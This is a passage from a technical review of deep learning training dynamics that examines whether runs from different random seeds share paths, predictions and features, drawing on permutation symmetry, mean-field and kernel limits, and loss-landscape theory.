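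A match can also fail when the search works well, because the algorithm minimises the distance between the weights, and the permutation with the smallest distance need not have the lowest barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues also suggest that thin networks may have symmetries other than permutations.

A barrier can also come from the averaging itself. Suppose we match two neurons whose summed inputs each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. In the first hidden layer, a neuron with the average of their weights has a summed input with this variance:

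(1 + ρ)/2

If ρ is 0.5, the variance falls to 0.75, and later layers receive weaker signals than either network was trained on. Jordan and colleagues found that this collapse can remain after matching and proposed rescaling the responses to correct it. Kwok and colleagues used layer normalization, which rescales responses within each layer, so this collapse is a less likely explanation for their barriers.

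Their best evidence for a real difference comes from comparing the features of the finished copies with CKA, which ignores the order of the neurons and so requires no matching. The features differed more after earlier and larger perturbations, and pairs with higher barriers had less similar features. A permutation alone cannot produce this pattern, but it is only a correlation, and even pairs without a barrier had somewhat different features.

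Recent work has looked at wider symmetries. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged, so varying c gradually traces a curve of constant loss. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) describes how Zhao and colleagues use continuous symmetries like this one to construct curves between solutions. The paper's own theorem, which concerns shallow networks, doesn't identify permutations or state that straight lines connect the solutions.

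Curves of this kind may not explain the barriers between runs. In the two-weight network, rescaling moves a solution from (1, 1) to (c, 1/c), but no positive c moves it to (−1, −1). Kwok and colleagues tested only permutations, so a broader search might connect their copies.

### What repeats from seed to seed

Runs that end in different places can still move in similar ways. Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023), in *No Wrong Turns*, measured how directly each training step heads for the run's own endpoint. They trained a network once to find its final weights w(T), then repeated exactly the same run and computed the cosine of the angle between the gradient G and the remaining difference in weights:

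γ = G · (w(t) − w(T)) / ( ‖G‖ ‖w(t) − w(T)‖ )

γ is 1 when the next step points straight at the endpoint, 0 when it is perpendicular to that direction, and negative when it points away. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, γ was never negative and mostly stayed between 0.0075 and 0.02. Different seeds gave nearly the same curve. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, γ was negative a few times, and for a small language model it stayed above 0.05 after the second epoch.

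These cosines are small. At γ = 0.01 the angle is about 89.4 degrees, so the step is almost perpendicular to the direction of the endpoint. Even if every step had the ideal size, each would multiply the distance to the endpoint by √(1 − γ²) ≈ 0.99995, so halving that distance would take about 14,000 steps.

Part of the alignment is automatic, because the endpoint is the sum of all the steps. Guille-Escuret and colleagues calculated that a random walk in a very high-dimensional space has a cosine of about 1/√(T − t) when T − t steps remain. With 10,000 steps to go, that gives 0.01, the same size as in the image classifier. But a random walk's cosine rises as the end approaches, while the networks' cosine stayed roughly constant for most of training. Two artificial functions, one very noisy and one very uneven, gave erratic and sometimes negative values, so steady progress is a real property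 of these networks. It describes how each run approaches its own endpoint, so runs A and B could both show it while heading in opposite directions.

In *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2025) compared the checkpoints within a run. They treated each checkpoint as an arrow from the origin and averaged the cosine between every pair of arrows. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average was 0.764. When they switched off weight decay and momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), the path became more direct and the average rose to 0.979, but accuracy fell by about 8%.

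In the standard run, the direction of the weights had largely settled after about 30 of 90 epochs, although the weights kept changing. Much of the later movement was back and forth, with successive changes often pointing more than 90 degrees apart.

Singh and colleagues then froze almost all of a ResNet-20's weights at different points in training on CIFAR-10, leaving only the 1,376 weights in its normalization layers, about 0.5% of the total, free to change. Freezing the rest from the start gave 54.8% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for full training. Freezing them after about 40 of 160 epochs lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues found that the basin a ResNet-20 ends up in is set after only 3% of training, so training the other weights apparently still improves accuracy long after that.

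The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available checkpoints. From 14 million to 12 billion weights, the larger the model, the more similar in direction the checkpoints of a run were. Singh and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In the limit of very wide networks, training that keeps the features stable leaves the direction of the weights almost unchanged. If each run keeps its own random starting direction, the raw weights of different runs stay almost perpendicular throughout training.

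## Do different runs pass through the same predictions and features?

Image classifiers usually end in different parts of weight space, even when they start from the same weights and differ only in the order of their data. They may still make the same predictions along the way, as the two-weight network did. The simplest test is to compare which examples each run gets right at each stage.

### Which examples do networks learn first?

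Two networks can each classify 60% of the same images correctly but differ in which ones they get right. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, tested whether different runs learn the same images. They trained groups of networks from different random starts and recorded which images each network classified correctly throughout training.

Their basic measure, TP-agreement, is the share of networks in a group that classify an image x correctly at epoch e. Averaging it over all E epochs gives the image's accessibility score:

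A(x) = (1/E) Σₑ TPAₑ(x)

Networks learn an image with a high score early, and an image with a low score late or never.

Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured each image's TP-agreement, the fraction of networks that classify it correctly. The values clustered at the two extremes, 0 and 1. Suppose each network classifies half the images correctly. If they all learned in exactly the same order, every image would have a TP-agreement of 0 or 1. If their successes were independent, most images would have a TP-agreement between 0.3 and 0.7, and the chance that all or none of the networks got a given image right would be about one in 67 million.

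The accessibility scores of separate groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another modern design, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older and less accurate AlexNet. Different architectures learned the same examples first, and the more powerful ones then learned more. The pattern appeared on training and test images and in a text classification task.

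These correlations compare group averages, which smooth out the peculiarities of single runs. If two single runs have a correlation of r, the averages of two groups of n runs have a correlation of about:

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For groups of 13, a correlation of 0.99 between the averages would correspond to about 0.88 between two single runs. That is still strong agreement, but each run could still learn some images earlier or later than usual.

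Hacohen and colleagues tested whether networks share a learning order simply because some images are harder for any learner, in which case the order would reveal little about neural networks. They used AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers. It learned the images in a different order, which had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order in one comparison and 0.05 in another.

The shared order also depended on the data. It disappeared when the images were artificial striped patterns called Gabor patches, when the classes were overlapping clouds of random points, or when the labels were random. The shared order therefore seems to come from the combination of neural networks and natural data. In *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2022) propose more specifically that it reflects basic statistics of the images.

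Learning to classify images correctly in the same order is also a fairly coarse kind of agreement. Two networks can share that order but differ in their confidence and in the wrong labels they give to images they have not yet learned.

### A map of predictions

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* compares the full set of probabilities that networks assign. It treats a network's predictions on N images as one probability distribution over all possible ways of labelling the whole set. If the network gives label yₙ of image n the probability pₙ(yₙ), the probability of a complete labelling is the product:

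P(y₁, …, y_N) = p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_N(y_N)

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images and ten labels. Nine of the probabilities a network assigns to an image determine the tenth, so its predictions on the whole training set are a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Networks with different architectures can be compared in this space, although their weights cannot be compared directly. Training usually starts near "ignorance", the point where all labels are equally likely, and moves towards "truth", the point where every correct label has probability one.

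The shortest path between these points, on which the paper measures progress, is called a geodesic. For each image, the square roots of the ten probabilities form an arrow of length 1, because their squares add up to 1. The arrow's tip lies on a sphere, and the shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc. If δ is the angle between the arrows for ignorance and truth, the point a fraction α of the way along the arc is:

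√p(α) = [sin((1−α)δ) / sin δ] √p(ignorance) + [sin(αδ) / sin δ] √p(truth)

With ten labels, δ is about 72 degrees. Halfway along the arc, every image's correct label has a probability of about 66%. All images improve together on this route, and the correct label becomes the most likely one as soon as the path leaves ignorance, so the error rate is zero from then on.

Real networks learn some images much earlier than others, so their paths have to leave the geodesic. In the experiments, the paths were close to the geodesic at the start and end of training but far from it in between. The paper suggests this may be because networks learn easy images early and confusing ones late, which fits Hacohen and colleagues' finding that networks learn images in a shared order.

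To draw the paths, the researchers used intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), which works from the distances between networks:

1. They computed the Bhattacharyya distance between every pair of checkpoints and put the results in a table D.
2. They centred the table so that every row and column sums to zero. In matrix form this is W = −LDL/2, where multiplying by L subtracts the averages.
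3. They split W into independent directions, each with an eigenvalue Λₖ that measures how much the direction contributes.
4. They gave each checkpoint u a coordinate Xᵤₖ along each direction, and kept the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

With all directions included, the map reproduces the original distances exactly:

d(P_u, P_v) = Σₖ sign(Λₖ) (Xᵤₖ − Xᵥₖ)²

Some directions on the map have negative eigenvalues because the Bhattacharyya distance doesn't behave like a squared distance in ordinary space. Differences along these directions reduce the total distance, so two networks can look far apart on the map while making almost the same predictions. On CIFAR-10, the second most important direction had a negative eigenvalue.

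A measure called explained stress describes how much of the centred table the first d directions preserve:

1 − √( Σ_{k>d} Λₖ² / Σₖ Λₖ² )

### What the map shows

The CIFAR-10 data came from 2,296 training runs. The runs combined six networks (one fully connected, four convolutional and one vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions) with three optimizers, several batch sizes and ten random seeds. Some runs also used weight decay or random changes to the images. Saving each run at about 70 points gave 151,407 checkpoints.

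The ImageNet study was much smaller. It used two residual networks with five random starts each and a vision transformer with three, for a total of 792 checkpoints.

| Predictions | Stress explained by 3 dimensions | Stress explained by 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | about 84% | 96% |

A single long random walk would score about 92% in three dimensions by the same formula, so a high score for one run would mean little. But if 2,296 random walks went in unrelated directions, three dimensions would explain less than 0.1% of the stress. The evidence for a common structure is that many different networks share the same few dimensions.

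When the researchers grouped runs by the distance between their paths, the groups still corresponded mainly to architectures. Convolutional networks formed one cluster, and fully connected networks and transformers formed another. Within each cluster, paths were about 0.1 apart on average at equal progress. Optimizer and batch size had the next largest effect, while weight decay had little. On test images, the architectures differed more, and fully connected networks and transformers each followed two different paths, depending on whether their training images had been randomly cropped and flipped.

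Some runs left the common surface for a while. About 1,500 checkpoints had the error rate of random guessing but were scattered away from ignorance, because the networks were confident in wrong answers. These checkpoints came from 370 runs, about one in six, and most came from 145 of those runs. Over half of these networks later reached zero training error, so further training brought them back to the surface.

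The data leave out most failed runs. The researchers started with 3,120 configurations, excluded the 824 whose training failed, and compared whole paths only among networks that reached zero training error. The results describe successful runs. A claim about nearly all runs would also have to count the failures, though many may have come from unsuitable combinations of settings rather than unlucky seeds.

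### Is a shared surface a shared curve?

Low dimension doesn't show that runs follow the same path, because even a two-dimensional surface has room for many routes. For example, two ships can sail between the same ports by widely separated routes, and a two-dimensional map can still show both voyages.

The paths may be low-dimensional largely because they share a start and an end. The researchers built a second map from only four points: ignorance, truth, and the average predictions of networks early and late in training. After they removed the checkpoints furthest from the truth, this map preserved the distances between networks about as well as the first eight dimensions of the original map. Such a map could fit either a single curve that leaves ignorance in one direction and approaches truth from another, or a band of curves with similar bends.

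*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* reports that networks fitting random labels also stay on a low-dimensional surface, whereas Hacohen and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels don't learn examples in a shared order. The two experiments used different networks, but together they suggest that runs can share a surface without learning the same images first.

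The distance between runs at equal progress is a more direct test. The typical gap between a run and its group's average stayed at 0.05 throughout training. On training images, the runs of each set-up therefore follow nearly the same curve, forming a thin tube of paths, and the tubes of different set-ups lie on one surface. On test images, the tubes were similar but widened slightly during training.

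This supports path typicality for successful runs. However, the 0.05 figure is a median, and each set-up had only ten seeds, so the median would hardly have changed if one of the ten had taken a different route.

The same paper includes an experiment relevant to robustness, in which the researchers trained a small convolutional network, AllCNN, on images with random labels and then continued training it with the correct labels. The second stage therefore began in a part of prediction space that ordinary runs never visit. The researchers used three sets of random labels and ten random starts.

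The networks that started from random labels turned back towards ignorance and came within 0.1 to 0.5 of it, whereas the shortest route from there to the truth stays at least 0.83 away from ignorance. By the time they had made about a quarter of the progress towards the truth, usually within three epochs, most were less than 0.15 from networks that had started normally. They joined the normal route at different points and by separate paths, so training did not simply undo the fit to the random labels and start again.

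Two different training set-ups are also about 0.15 apart, so the networks returned to the common surface but not necessarily to the narrow tube that ordinary runs follow. On test images, they came close to the ordinary runs midway through training, then moved away and ended with a higher error. The return was at best partial, and it depended on which images the researchers used to measure it.

### Why does a linear model trace the same kind of surface?

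Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that neural networks explore so little of prediction space because of the task. A lack of flexibility can't explain it, since neural networks can fit almost any labels. In their experiments, linear models trained on the same images as deep networks traced a similar surface, although the linear models did not fit the training data perfectly. A map built only from linear models also preserved the distances between the deep networks well.

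A linear model is simple enough to solve. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its residual is the list of differences between its predictions and the targets on the n training examples. With learning rate α, one step of gradient descent changes the residual r as follows:

r(t+1) = (I − αK) r(t)

I is the identity matrix, and K is a table of how similar each pair of training inputs is. K has n independent directions, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. Each step shrinks the error in direction i to 1 − αλᵢ times its previous value.

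In natural images, text and sound, these eigenvalues fall very quickly. Mao and colleagues call such data "sloppy" and model the eigenvalues as λᵢ = e^(−(i−1)c), where a larger c means a faster fall. For example, if c = 1 and αλ₁ = 0.5, ten steps leave 0.1% of the error in the first direction, 13% in the second, 50% in the third and 78% in the fourth.

The equation also separates what runs share from what depends on the seed. If y is the list of targets, X the table of inputs and w₀ the starting weights, the residual at step t is:

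r(t) = −(I − αK)ᵗ y + (I − αK)ᵗ X w₀

The term with y is the same for every run, so it traces a single curve. The term with w₀ depends on the seed and spreads the runs around that curve. Mao and colleagues show that the targets account for most of the surface's largest dimensions, while the starting weights account for the many small ones.

Three quantities control how many dimensions the surface has:

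- **The data:** c measures how quickly the eigenvalues fall.
- **The starting weights:** what matters is their typical size σ_w relative to the size σ* of the weights that generated the targets. Small starting weights put all runs near the same initial predictions.
- **The length of training:** more steps let the runs explore more directions.

If σ*/σ_w is at least about 9, there is a continuous range of conditions in which fewer than three dimensions capture 95% of the variance. When the starting weights are relatively large and the eigenvalues fall slowly, the surface has many dimensions however long training lasts. The earlier paper's experiments on artificial data fit this pattern, since networks that began from ten very different sets of predictions quickly converged to one surface when the data were sloppy but stayed more clearly separated when the data were not.

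The analysis extends to SGD. With batches of b examples, the upper bound on the size of dimension i relative to the largest one becomes, for the first few dimensions:

4ρ^(−(i−1)) + (1/‖y‖²)(σ_w²/α + α/b)

ρ is a number above 1 that depends on the range of the eigenvalues. The term with ρ shrinks from one dimension to the next, while σ_w²/α comes from the random start and α/b from the random batches. Larger targets reduce the effect of both kinds of randomness.

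In this model, runs that share a surface also share a curve. After t steps, the predictions of two runs with starting weights w₀ and w₀′ differ on the training examples by (I − αK)ᵗ X(w₀ − w₀′). This difference shrinks in every direction, so the predictions steadily converge. Predictions on new examples may not converge, because gradient descent moves the weights only along combinations of the training inputs. If there are more weights than examples, part of the random start never changes. This may be one reason deep networks agree less on test images than on training images.

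But the linear model can't show whether training runs branch, because its loss is convex and has no saddles. Even the two-weight network has a saddle, and a tiny change near it determines which branch a run takes. The linear analysis gives a good explanation for why the surface has few dimensions, but it doesn't show that runs of deep networks, which can branch, will stay together on it.

### Can one network use another's features?

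Gu and colleagues compared internal features by building hybrids of two networks, a technique they call neural network grafting. To join the networks after layer ℓ, they copied layers 1 to ℓ from the first network and layers ℓ + 2 onwards from the second. They then trained only layer ℓ + 1, so that its neurons' summed inputs g matched those in the second network as closely as possible:

(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ ‖gₖ(hybrid; xᵢ) − gₖ(network 2; xᵢ)‖²

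Here i indexes the N training images and k indexes the neurons in the layer. If the hybrid's error on new images is about the same as the second network's, the first network's features can work about as well as the second's.

In their main test, Gu and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights drawn by the same method. They saved both networks at the same points in training and joined them at each of 12 layers, which raised the error only slightly at every stage. Even after alignment and scaling to a variance of 1, corresponding weights typically differed by more than 0.6 in every layer at every stage.

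Weights with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ typically differ by √(2(1 − ρ)). A difference of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82, while unrelated weights would differ by about 1.41. If the alignment worked, a value above 0.6 shows that the networks differ in more than the order of their neurons, but it doesn't show that their weights are unrelated.

Grafting is designed to ignore some differences between features. When Gu and colleagues joined the networks after layer 6, the hybrid's layer 7 features differed a lot from the second network's, but the difference shrank in later layers. ReLU neurons discard negative inputs, for example, so two networks that differ only in those inputs behave the same from then on. A measure such as CKA, which compares layers directly, would still count that difference. This could partly explain why Kwok and colleagues found different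 features in networks that had started almost identically, although their training set-up was also different.

The retrained layer makes the test easier to pass because it can recombine the first network's features in any way a single layer allows. A successful graft therefore shows that these features contain the information the second network needs, not that the two networks have the same features. Gu and colleagues report that grafts still don't always succeed, and those between some of their other networks failed badly.

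Those failures came from two networks whose starting weights were drawn from different distributions, one uniform and one bell-shaped (he_uniform and he_normal in common software). Grafts between them worked much better later in training, so Gu and colleagues concluded that the two networks took different paths to the same point.

A difference in speed might explain part of this result. After two epochs, the network with uniform starting weights had 19% accuracy, and the other had 57%. Gu and colleagues paired checkpoints from the same time step, so they attached the early layers of a network that had learned little to the later layers of one that had learned much more. The combined network would probably perform badly even if both networks were on the same path and one was behind. Pairing checkpoints with equal accuracy would help separate a difference in speed from a difference in path.

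Something other than the choice of method, such as the delay, may have caused much of the early mismatch. Both methods normally give the weights the same variance, and the sum of many independent random terms roughly follows a bell curve whatever the distribution of each term. In wide layers, the two networks should therefore begin with quite similar features.

### Does a convex problem have a single path?

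Gu and colleagues connect their experiments to a theorem about networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer. In this mean-field limit, a distribution replaces the list of neurons, so the order of the neurons no longer matters.

They describe each neuron by the list v of its summed inputs on all the training images, and each layer by the density p(v) of neurons with that list. The weight between a neuron v′ in one layer and a neuron v in the next is w(v, v′). For a fully connected layer with activation h, the weights and densities have to fit together as follows:

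∫ h(v′) w(v, v′) p(v′) dv′ = v

The left side adds up the signals the neuron receives, and the right side is what that sum should be. The equation is difficult because it multiplies two unknowns, w and p. For example, the pairs (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) both satisfy the condition up = 1, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) doesn't, because its product is about 1.56. The set of solutions is curved, so the problem isn't convex.

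The solution is to treat the products as the unknowns. If u(v) is the weight from neuron v in the last hidden layer to the output, the new variables are:

w̃(v, v′) = w(v, v′) p(v) p(v′)
ũ(v) = u(v) p(v)

Multiplying the earlier equation by p(v) and substituting gives:

∫ h(v′) w̃(v, v′) dv′ = v p(v)

The unknowns w̃ and p now appear only separately, so mixing two solutions gives another solution. The network's output, ∫ h(v) ũ(v) dv, is also linear in the new variables. The penalty on large output weights changes from ∫ ‖u‖² p dv to ∫ ‖ũ‖²/p dv, which is convex because a²/b is convex in a and b when b is positive. The penalties on the other layers work similarly. The theorem's conclusion is that, for networks of this kind, the whole training problem is convex in w̃, p and ũ.

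Gu and colleagues tested this idea with the two networks that had reached 19% and 57% accuracy. They constructed networks whose features were mixtures of those two networks' features, and the loss along the way formed a convex curve, which it did not when they averaged the weights directly. The result fits the theorem, but it covers only one line through a very large space.

Convexity rules out local minima that are worse than the global minimum, but it doesn't guarantee a single minimum or a single path. In two dimensions, the function x²/2 is convex, and every point on the line x = 0 is a minimum. The function (x² + y²)/2 has a single minimum at the origin, but the path to it still depends on the starting point, since gradient flow from (1, 0) and from (0, 1) follows different lines that meet only at the origin.

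Convexity would help runs with similar starts stay together if training were gradient flow in the convex variables. For two such runs x(t) and y(t) on a convex function f:

d/dt ‖x − y‖² = −2 (∇f(x) − ∇f(y)) · (x − y) ≤ 0

In the linear model, the distance between two runs can never grow, which is why they converge on the training examples. But real training follows the gradient in the weights, and a change of variables generally turns gradient descent into a different kind of motion.

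The two-weight network shows how much difference this can make. Its loss, (m − 1)²/2, is convex in the product m = ab, but gradient flow in a and b moves the product as follows:

dm/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − m)

How fast m changes depends on the individual weights. At m = 0.5, it changes about 25 times as fast in a network with weights (5, 0.1) as in one with two equal weights. A run that starts at (0.1, −0.1) converges to the saddle at m = 0, even though the loss as a function of m has its only minimum at m = 1. Gu and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the original variables reaches a stationary point of the convex problem, but only under certain conditions.

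Gu and colleagues explain the shared path by proposing that the distribution of features follows a differential equation, and that every run starts with almost the same distribution because the starting weights are drawn by the same method. They infer this equation from the match between their runs but do not derive it. If the equation is deterministic, smooth enough and independent of which individual neurons a run has, runs with exactly the same starting distribution must follow the same path, whether or not the problem is convex. Real networks have finitely many neurons, so their starting distributions differ slightly, and their paths stay close only if training doesn't amplify those differences too much.

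## Why would large networks make training runs alike?

Gu and colleagues' explanation for shared paths assumes that every run starts with almost the same distribution of neurons. The assumption becomes more accurate as networks get wider, for the same reason that a poll becomes more accurate with more respondents.

Suppose each neuron contributes a random amount to some quantity, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the contributions are independent. Variances of independent terms add up, so the sum over m neurons has a variance of m and a standard deviation of √m. Dividing by m gives the standard deviation of the average:

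√m / m = 1/√m

The average varies between seeds by about 10% with 100 neurons and about 1% with 10,000. Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if it is random in a small system but nearly the same in every large one.

Self-averaging makes averages predictable, but each neuron in a wide network is still as random as one in a narrow network. The calculation also covers only the start of training, when the neurons are independent. After the first step, each neuron's weights depend on the network's output, and therefore on all the other neurons.

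### From single neurons to a distribution

Consider a network with one hidden layer whose output is the average of its neurons' contributions:

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ σ(x; θⱼ)

Here θⱼ stands for all the weights of neuron j, and σ(x; θⱼ) is its contribution. For a neuron with input weights w, activation h and output weight a, this is a·h(w·x). We take half the average squared error as the loss and multiply the learning rate by m, so that the neurons' speed doesn't depend on the width. Gradient flow then moves neuron j as follows:

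dθⱼ/dt = E[ (y − f(x)) ∇σ(x; θⱼ) ]

E is the average over the examples, y is the target, and ∇σ is the direction in which the neuron's contribution rises fastest. Where the output is too low, the error pushes every neuron to contribute more.

The other neurons affect neuron j only through the output f(x), which is an average. In a wide network, this average hardly depends on the seed, and no single neuron has much influence on it. The other neurons therefore influence neuron j in almost the same way in every run. Physicists call this a mean-field description, because each neuron responds only to the average of all of them.

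We can now replace the list of neurons with their density ρ(θ), which gives the share of neurons near each setting of the weights. The output becomes an integral, and every neuron at θ moves with the same velocity v:

f(x) = ∫ σ(x; θ) ρ(θ) dθ

v(θ) = E[ (y − f(x)) ∇σ(x; θ) ]

Training neither creates nor destroys neurons, so the density in a small region changes only when neurons flow in or out:

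∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv)

The symbol ∇· is the divergence, which measures the net flow out of a point. The same equation describes smoke drifting in the wind, except that here the wind depends on where the smoke is.

This equation contains no randomness. If the starting weights are independent draws from a distribution ρ₀, the neurons of a very wide network are distributed almost exactly as ρ₀, whatever the seed. All runs then start from the same density and follow the same equation, so they take the same path. The density also ignores the order of the neurons, so permutation symmetry no longer makes the runs differ.

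*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018), by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, proves that SGD stays close to this equation and gives explicit error bounds for finite networks. A later paper, *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019), gives bounds that do not depend on the number of inputs. The limit requires very many neurons and very small steps. *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input* (2024) concludes from such bounds that in some settings, but not all, studying the equation is enough to understand SGD.

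The result supports path typicality for one method of choosing the starting weights. A different method gives a different ρ₀, which may lead to a different solution. Mei and colleagues point out that neurons can't jump, so the share of neurons in each of two clusters stays constant as long as the clusters remain apart. Two networks that start with different shares may therefore keep those shares.

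### A wide version of the two-weight network

In the two-weight network, half of the runs go to each branch of solutions, so no path through the weights is typical. We can see what width changes by averaging m copies of its hidden neuron, each with its own weights aⱼ and bⱼ. If P is the average of the products aⱼbⱼ, the network turns x into Px, and gradient flow gives:

daⱼ/dt = bⱼ(1 − P)
dbⱼ/dt = aⱼ(1 − P)

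As before, the sum uⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼ keeps its sign and the difference vⱼ = aⱼ − bⱼ shrinks as long as P is below 1. Each neuron therefore still goes to one of two branches, depending on its random starting weights. But in a network with 10,000 neurons, these random choices average out within the network, so about half the neurons go to each branch in every run, give or take half a percentage point.

Width also makes the timing more regular. Each product aⱼbⱼ equals (uⱼ² − vⱼ²)/4, and early in training every uⱼ grows like e^t, while the vⱼ soon become negligible. P therefore grows in proportion to e^(2t) times the starting average of uⱼ². If that average is r times as large in one run as in another, the first run is ahead by (ln r)/2. For small, normally distributed starting weights, the time at which P reaches 0.5 varies as follows:

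| Neurons | Standard deviation of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 |

For comparison, P takes about 2.2 time units to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The delays between runs are a large fraction of that time with one neuron, but with 10,000 neurons the curves would be hard to tell apart on a plot.

### What if the features barely move?

Another way of making networks infinitely wide leads to a much simpler kind of training. Suppose we multiply the average of the neurons' contributions by a large number c. A given change in the output then requires a smaller change in each neuron. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* includes this scale factor and sets the speed of the neurons to:

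dθⱼ/dt = (1/c) E[ (y − f(x)) ∇σ(x; θⱼ) ]

To find how the output changes, we multiply each neuron's movement by its effect on the output and add up the results. The factor c cancels:

df(x)/dt = E[ K(x, x′) (y′ − f(x′)) ]

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σⱼ ∇σ(x; θⱼ) · ∇σ(x′; θⱼ)

Here E averages over the training examples x′ and their targets y′. The output still learns at normal speed, but each neuron moves only about 1/c as far. With the common choice c = √m, the neurons of a very wide network barely move, so K, the neural tangent kernel, keeps its starting value. This is called the kernel limit.

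K is an average over neurons, so it is nearly the same for every seed. With K fixed, the network learns like the linear model that Mao and colleagues solved.

The starting predictions are less regular because the average of m random contributions with mean zero has a typical size of about 1/√m, and multiplying by √m brings it back to about 1.

| | Mean-field limit | Kernel limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Average of the neurons | √m times the average |
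| Movement of each neuron | Substantial | About 1/√m |
| Features | Change during training | Stay as they were at the start |
| Starting predictions | Near zero for every seed | Different for each seed |

In the kernel limit, as in the linear model, the differences between runs fade on the training examples but can persist on new ones. More importantly, the features are alike only because they never change, so the kernel limit can't explain why Gu and colleagues' grafts worked if the grafted layers had learned their features. The mean-field limit is a better candidate because it predicts a shared path even though features can change.

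### A theorem about loss curves

Both of these limits describe how the neurons behave. Benning and Döring (2026), in *Gradient Span Algorithms Make Predictable Progress in High Dimension*, instead treat the loss landscape itself as random. In their opening experiment, they trained a network with about 2.3 million weights to recognise handwritten digits. They ran three optimizer settings from ten random starts each and recorded the loss for 120 steps. For each setting, the ten loss curves were nearly the same.

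Their theorem concerns a landscape f whose heights at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The average height can depend only on the distance from the origin. The covariance between the heights at two points x and y is:

Cov(f(x), f(y)) = (1/N) κ(‖x‖²/2, ‖y‖²/2, x·y)

N is the number of weights, and κ is a fixed function that depends only on the lengths of x and y and the angle between them. A rotated landscape is therefore as likely as the original.

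The theorem covers gradient span algorithms, which choose each new point as a combination of the starting point and the gradients so far:

xₙ = hₙ x₀ + Σₖ hₙₖ ∇f(xₖ), with k from 0 to n − 1

The coefficients may depend continuously on the heights seen so far and on the inner products among the gradients and the starting point. The most recent gradient must have a nonzero coefficient. Gradient descent, momentum methods and the conjugate gradient method fit this description.

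Benning and Döring also assume that κ is smooth and makes sense for every N, and that the heights and gradients at different points never determine one another exactly. The starting point must have a fixed length and be independent of the landscape. Then, for any fixed number of steps n, the following quantities converge in probability to fixed numbers as N grows:

- the loss at each of the first n steps
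- the length of each gradient
- all inner products among the gradients and the starting point.

These numbers depend on the algorithm, the average height, κ and the length of the starting point, but not on the starting point's direction or even on which landscape was drawn. So the largest gap between the loss curves of two runs over the first n steps tends to zero. The number of steps until the gradient becomes shorter than a given threshold is also predictable, except for borderline thresholds.

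### Why the loss becomes predictable

The proof relies on self-averaging over directions instead of neurons. At the starting point, the gradient has N components, each with a variance of order 1/N, so the sum of their squares is nearly the same in every run. After a step, the earlier heights and gradients predict the new height up to a variance of order 1/N, and they predict the new gradient along the directions the run has already covered. In the other directions, the new gradient has fresh random components, and its length along them is again nearly the same in every run. The same argument then applies to the next step.

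We can work out the first step for a simple landscape with average height 0 and covariance e^(−‖x−y‖²/2)/N. The starting height is close to 0, and the squared length of the gradient is close to 1. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the height is close to:

−η e^(−η²/2)

For η = 1, the height is about −0.61 regardless of the starting point or landscape. It can be negative because we measure it from the average. With 2.3 million weights, the remaining variation is less than 0.001.

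The theorem fixes the number of steps before letting N grow, so it doesn't show how large a network must be for its curves to agree over a long training run. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, expects the deviations to become exponentially unlikely as N grows, but doesn't prove this. He also lists SGD and Adam among the algorithms the theorem doesn't cover. Adam was one of the three settings in the experiment, and its curves agreed too, so the theorem explains only part of the results.

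A more serious question is whether real loss landscapes have no special directions. Benning gives the example of a loss that depends only on the position along one direction. Gradient descent is then effectively one-dimensional, and its loss curve can depend heavily on the starting point, however many weights there are. He excludes such landscapes because they don't resemble the ones in machine learning. But the labels in a training set make some directions more important than others, so real landscapes probably lie between this example and a landscape with no special directions.

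### The same loss curve in different places

Two runs can have the same loss curve and still end at different weights, as mirror-image runs of the two-weight network do. They can also learn different functions, since two classifiers with equal losses may misclassify different images.

Benning and Döring's theorem implies that, in the limit, the first n steps trace the same shape in every run, because the inner products determine all the lengths and angles along the path. But the theorem doesn't fix how that shape is oriented. If the starting weights point in random directions, two runs begin almost perpendicular to each other and can trace the same shape in unrelated directions, as independent random walks do.

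Rotating a random landscape with no special directions doesn't change its statistics, but rotating a neural network's weights generally mixes different neurons and changes the function. The theorem could therefore explain why runs have similar loss curves, but not why they would have similar predictions or features. It is consistent with a practice that Benning and Döring mention in automated machine learning, where researchers run a training set-up only once and treat the result as representative. They can learn the loss this way, but not whether another run would find the same solution.

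### When the limit starts at a saddle

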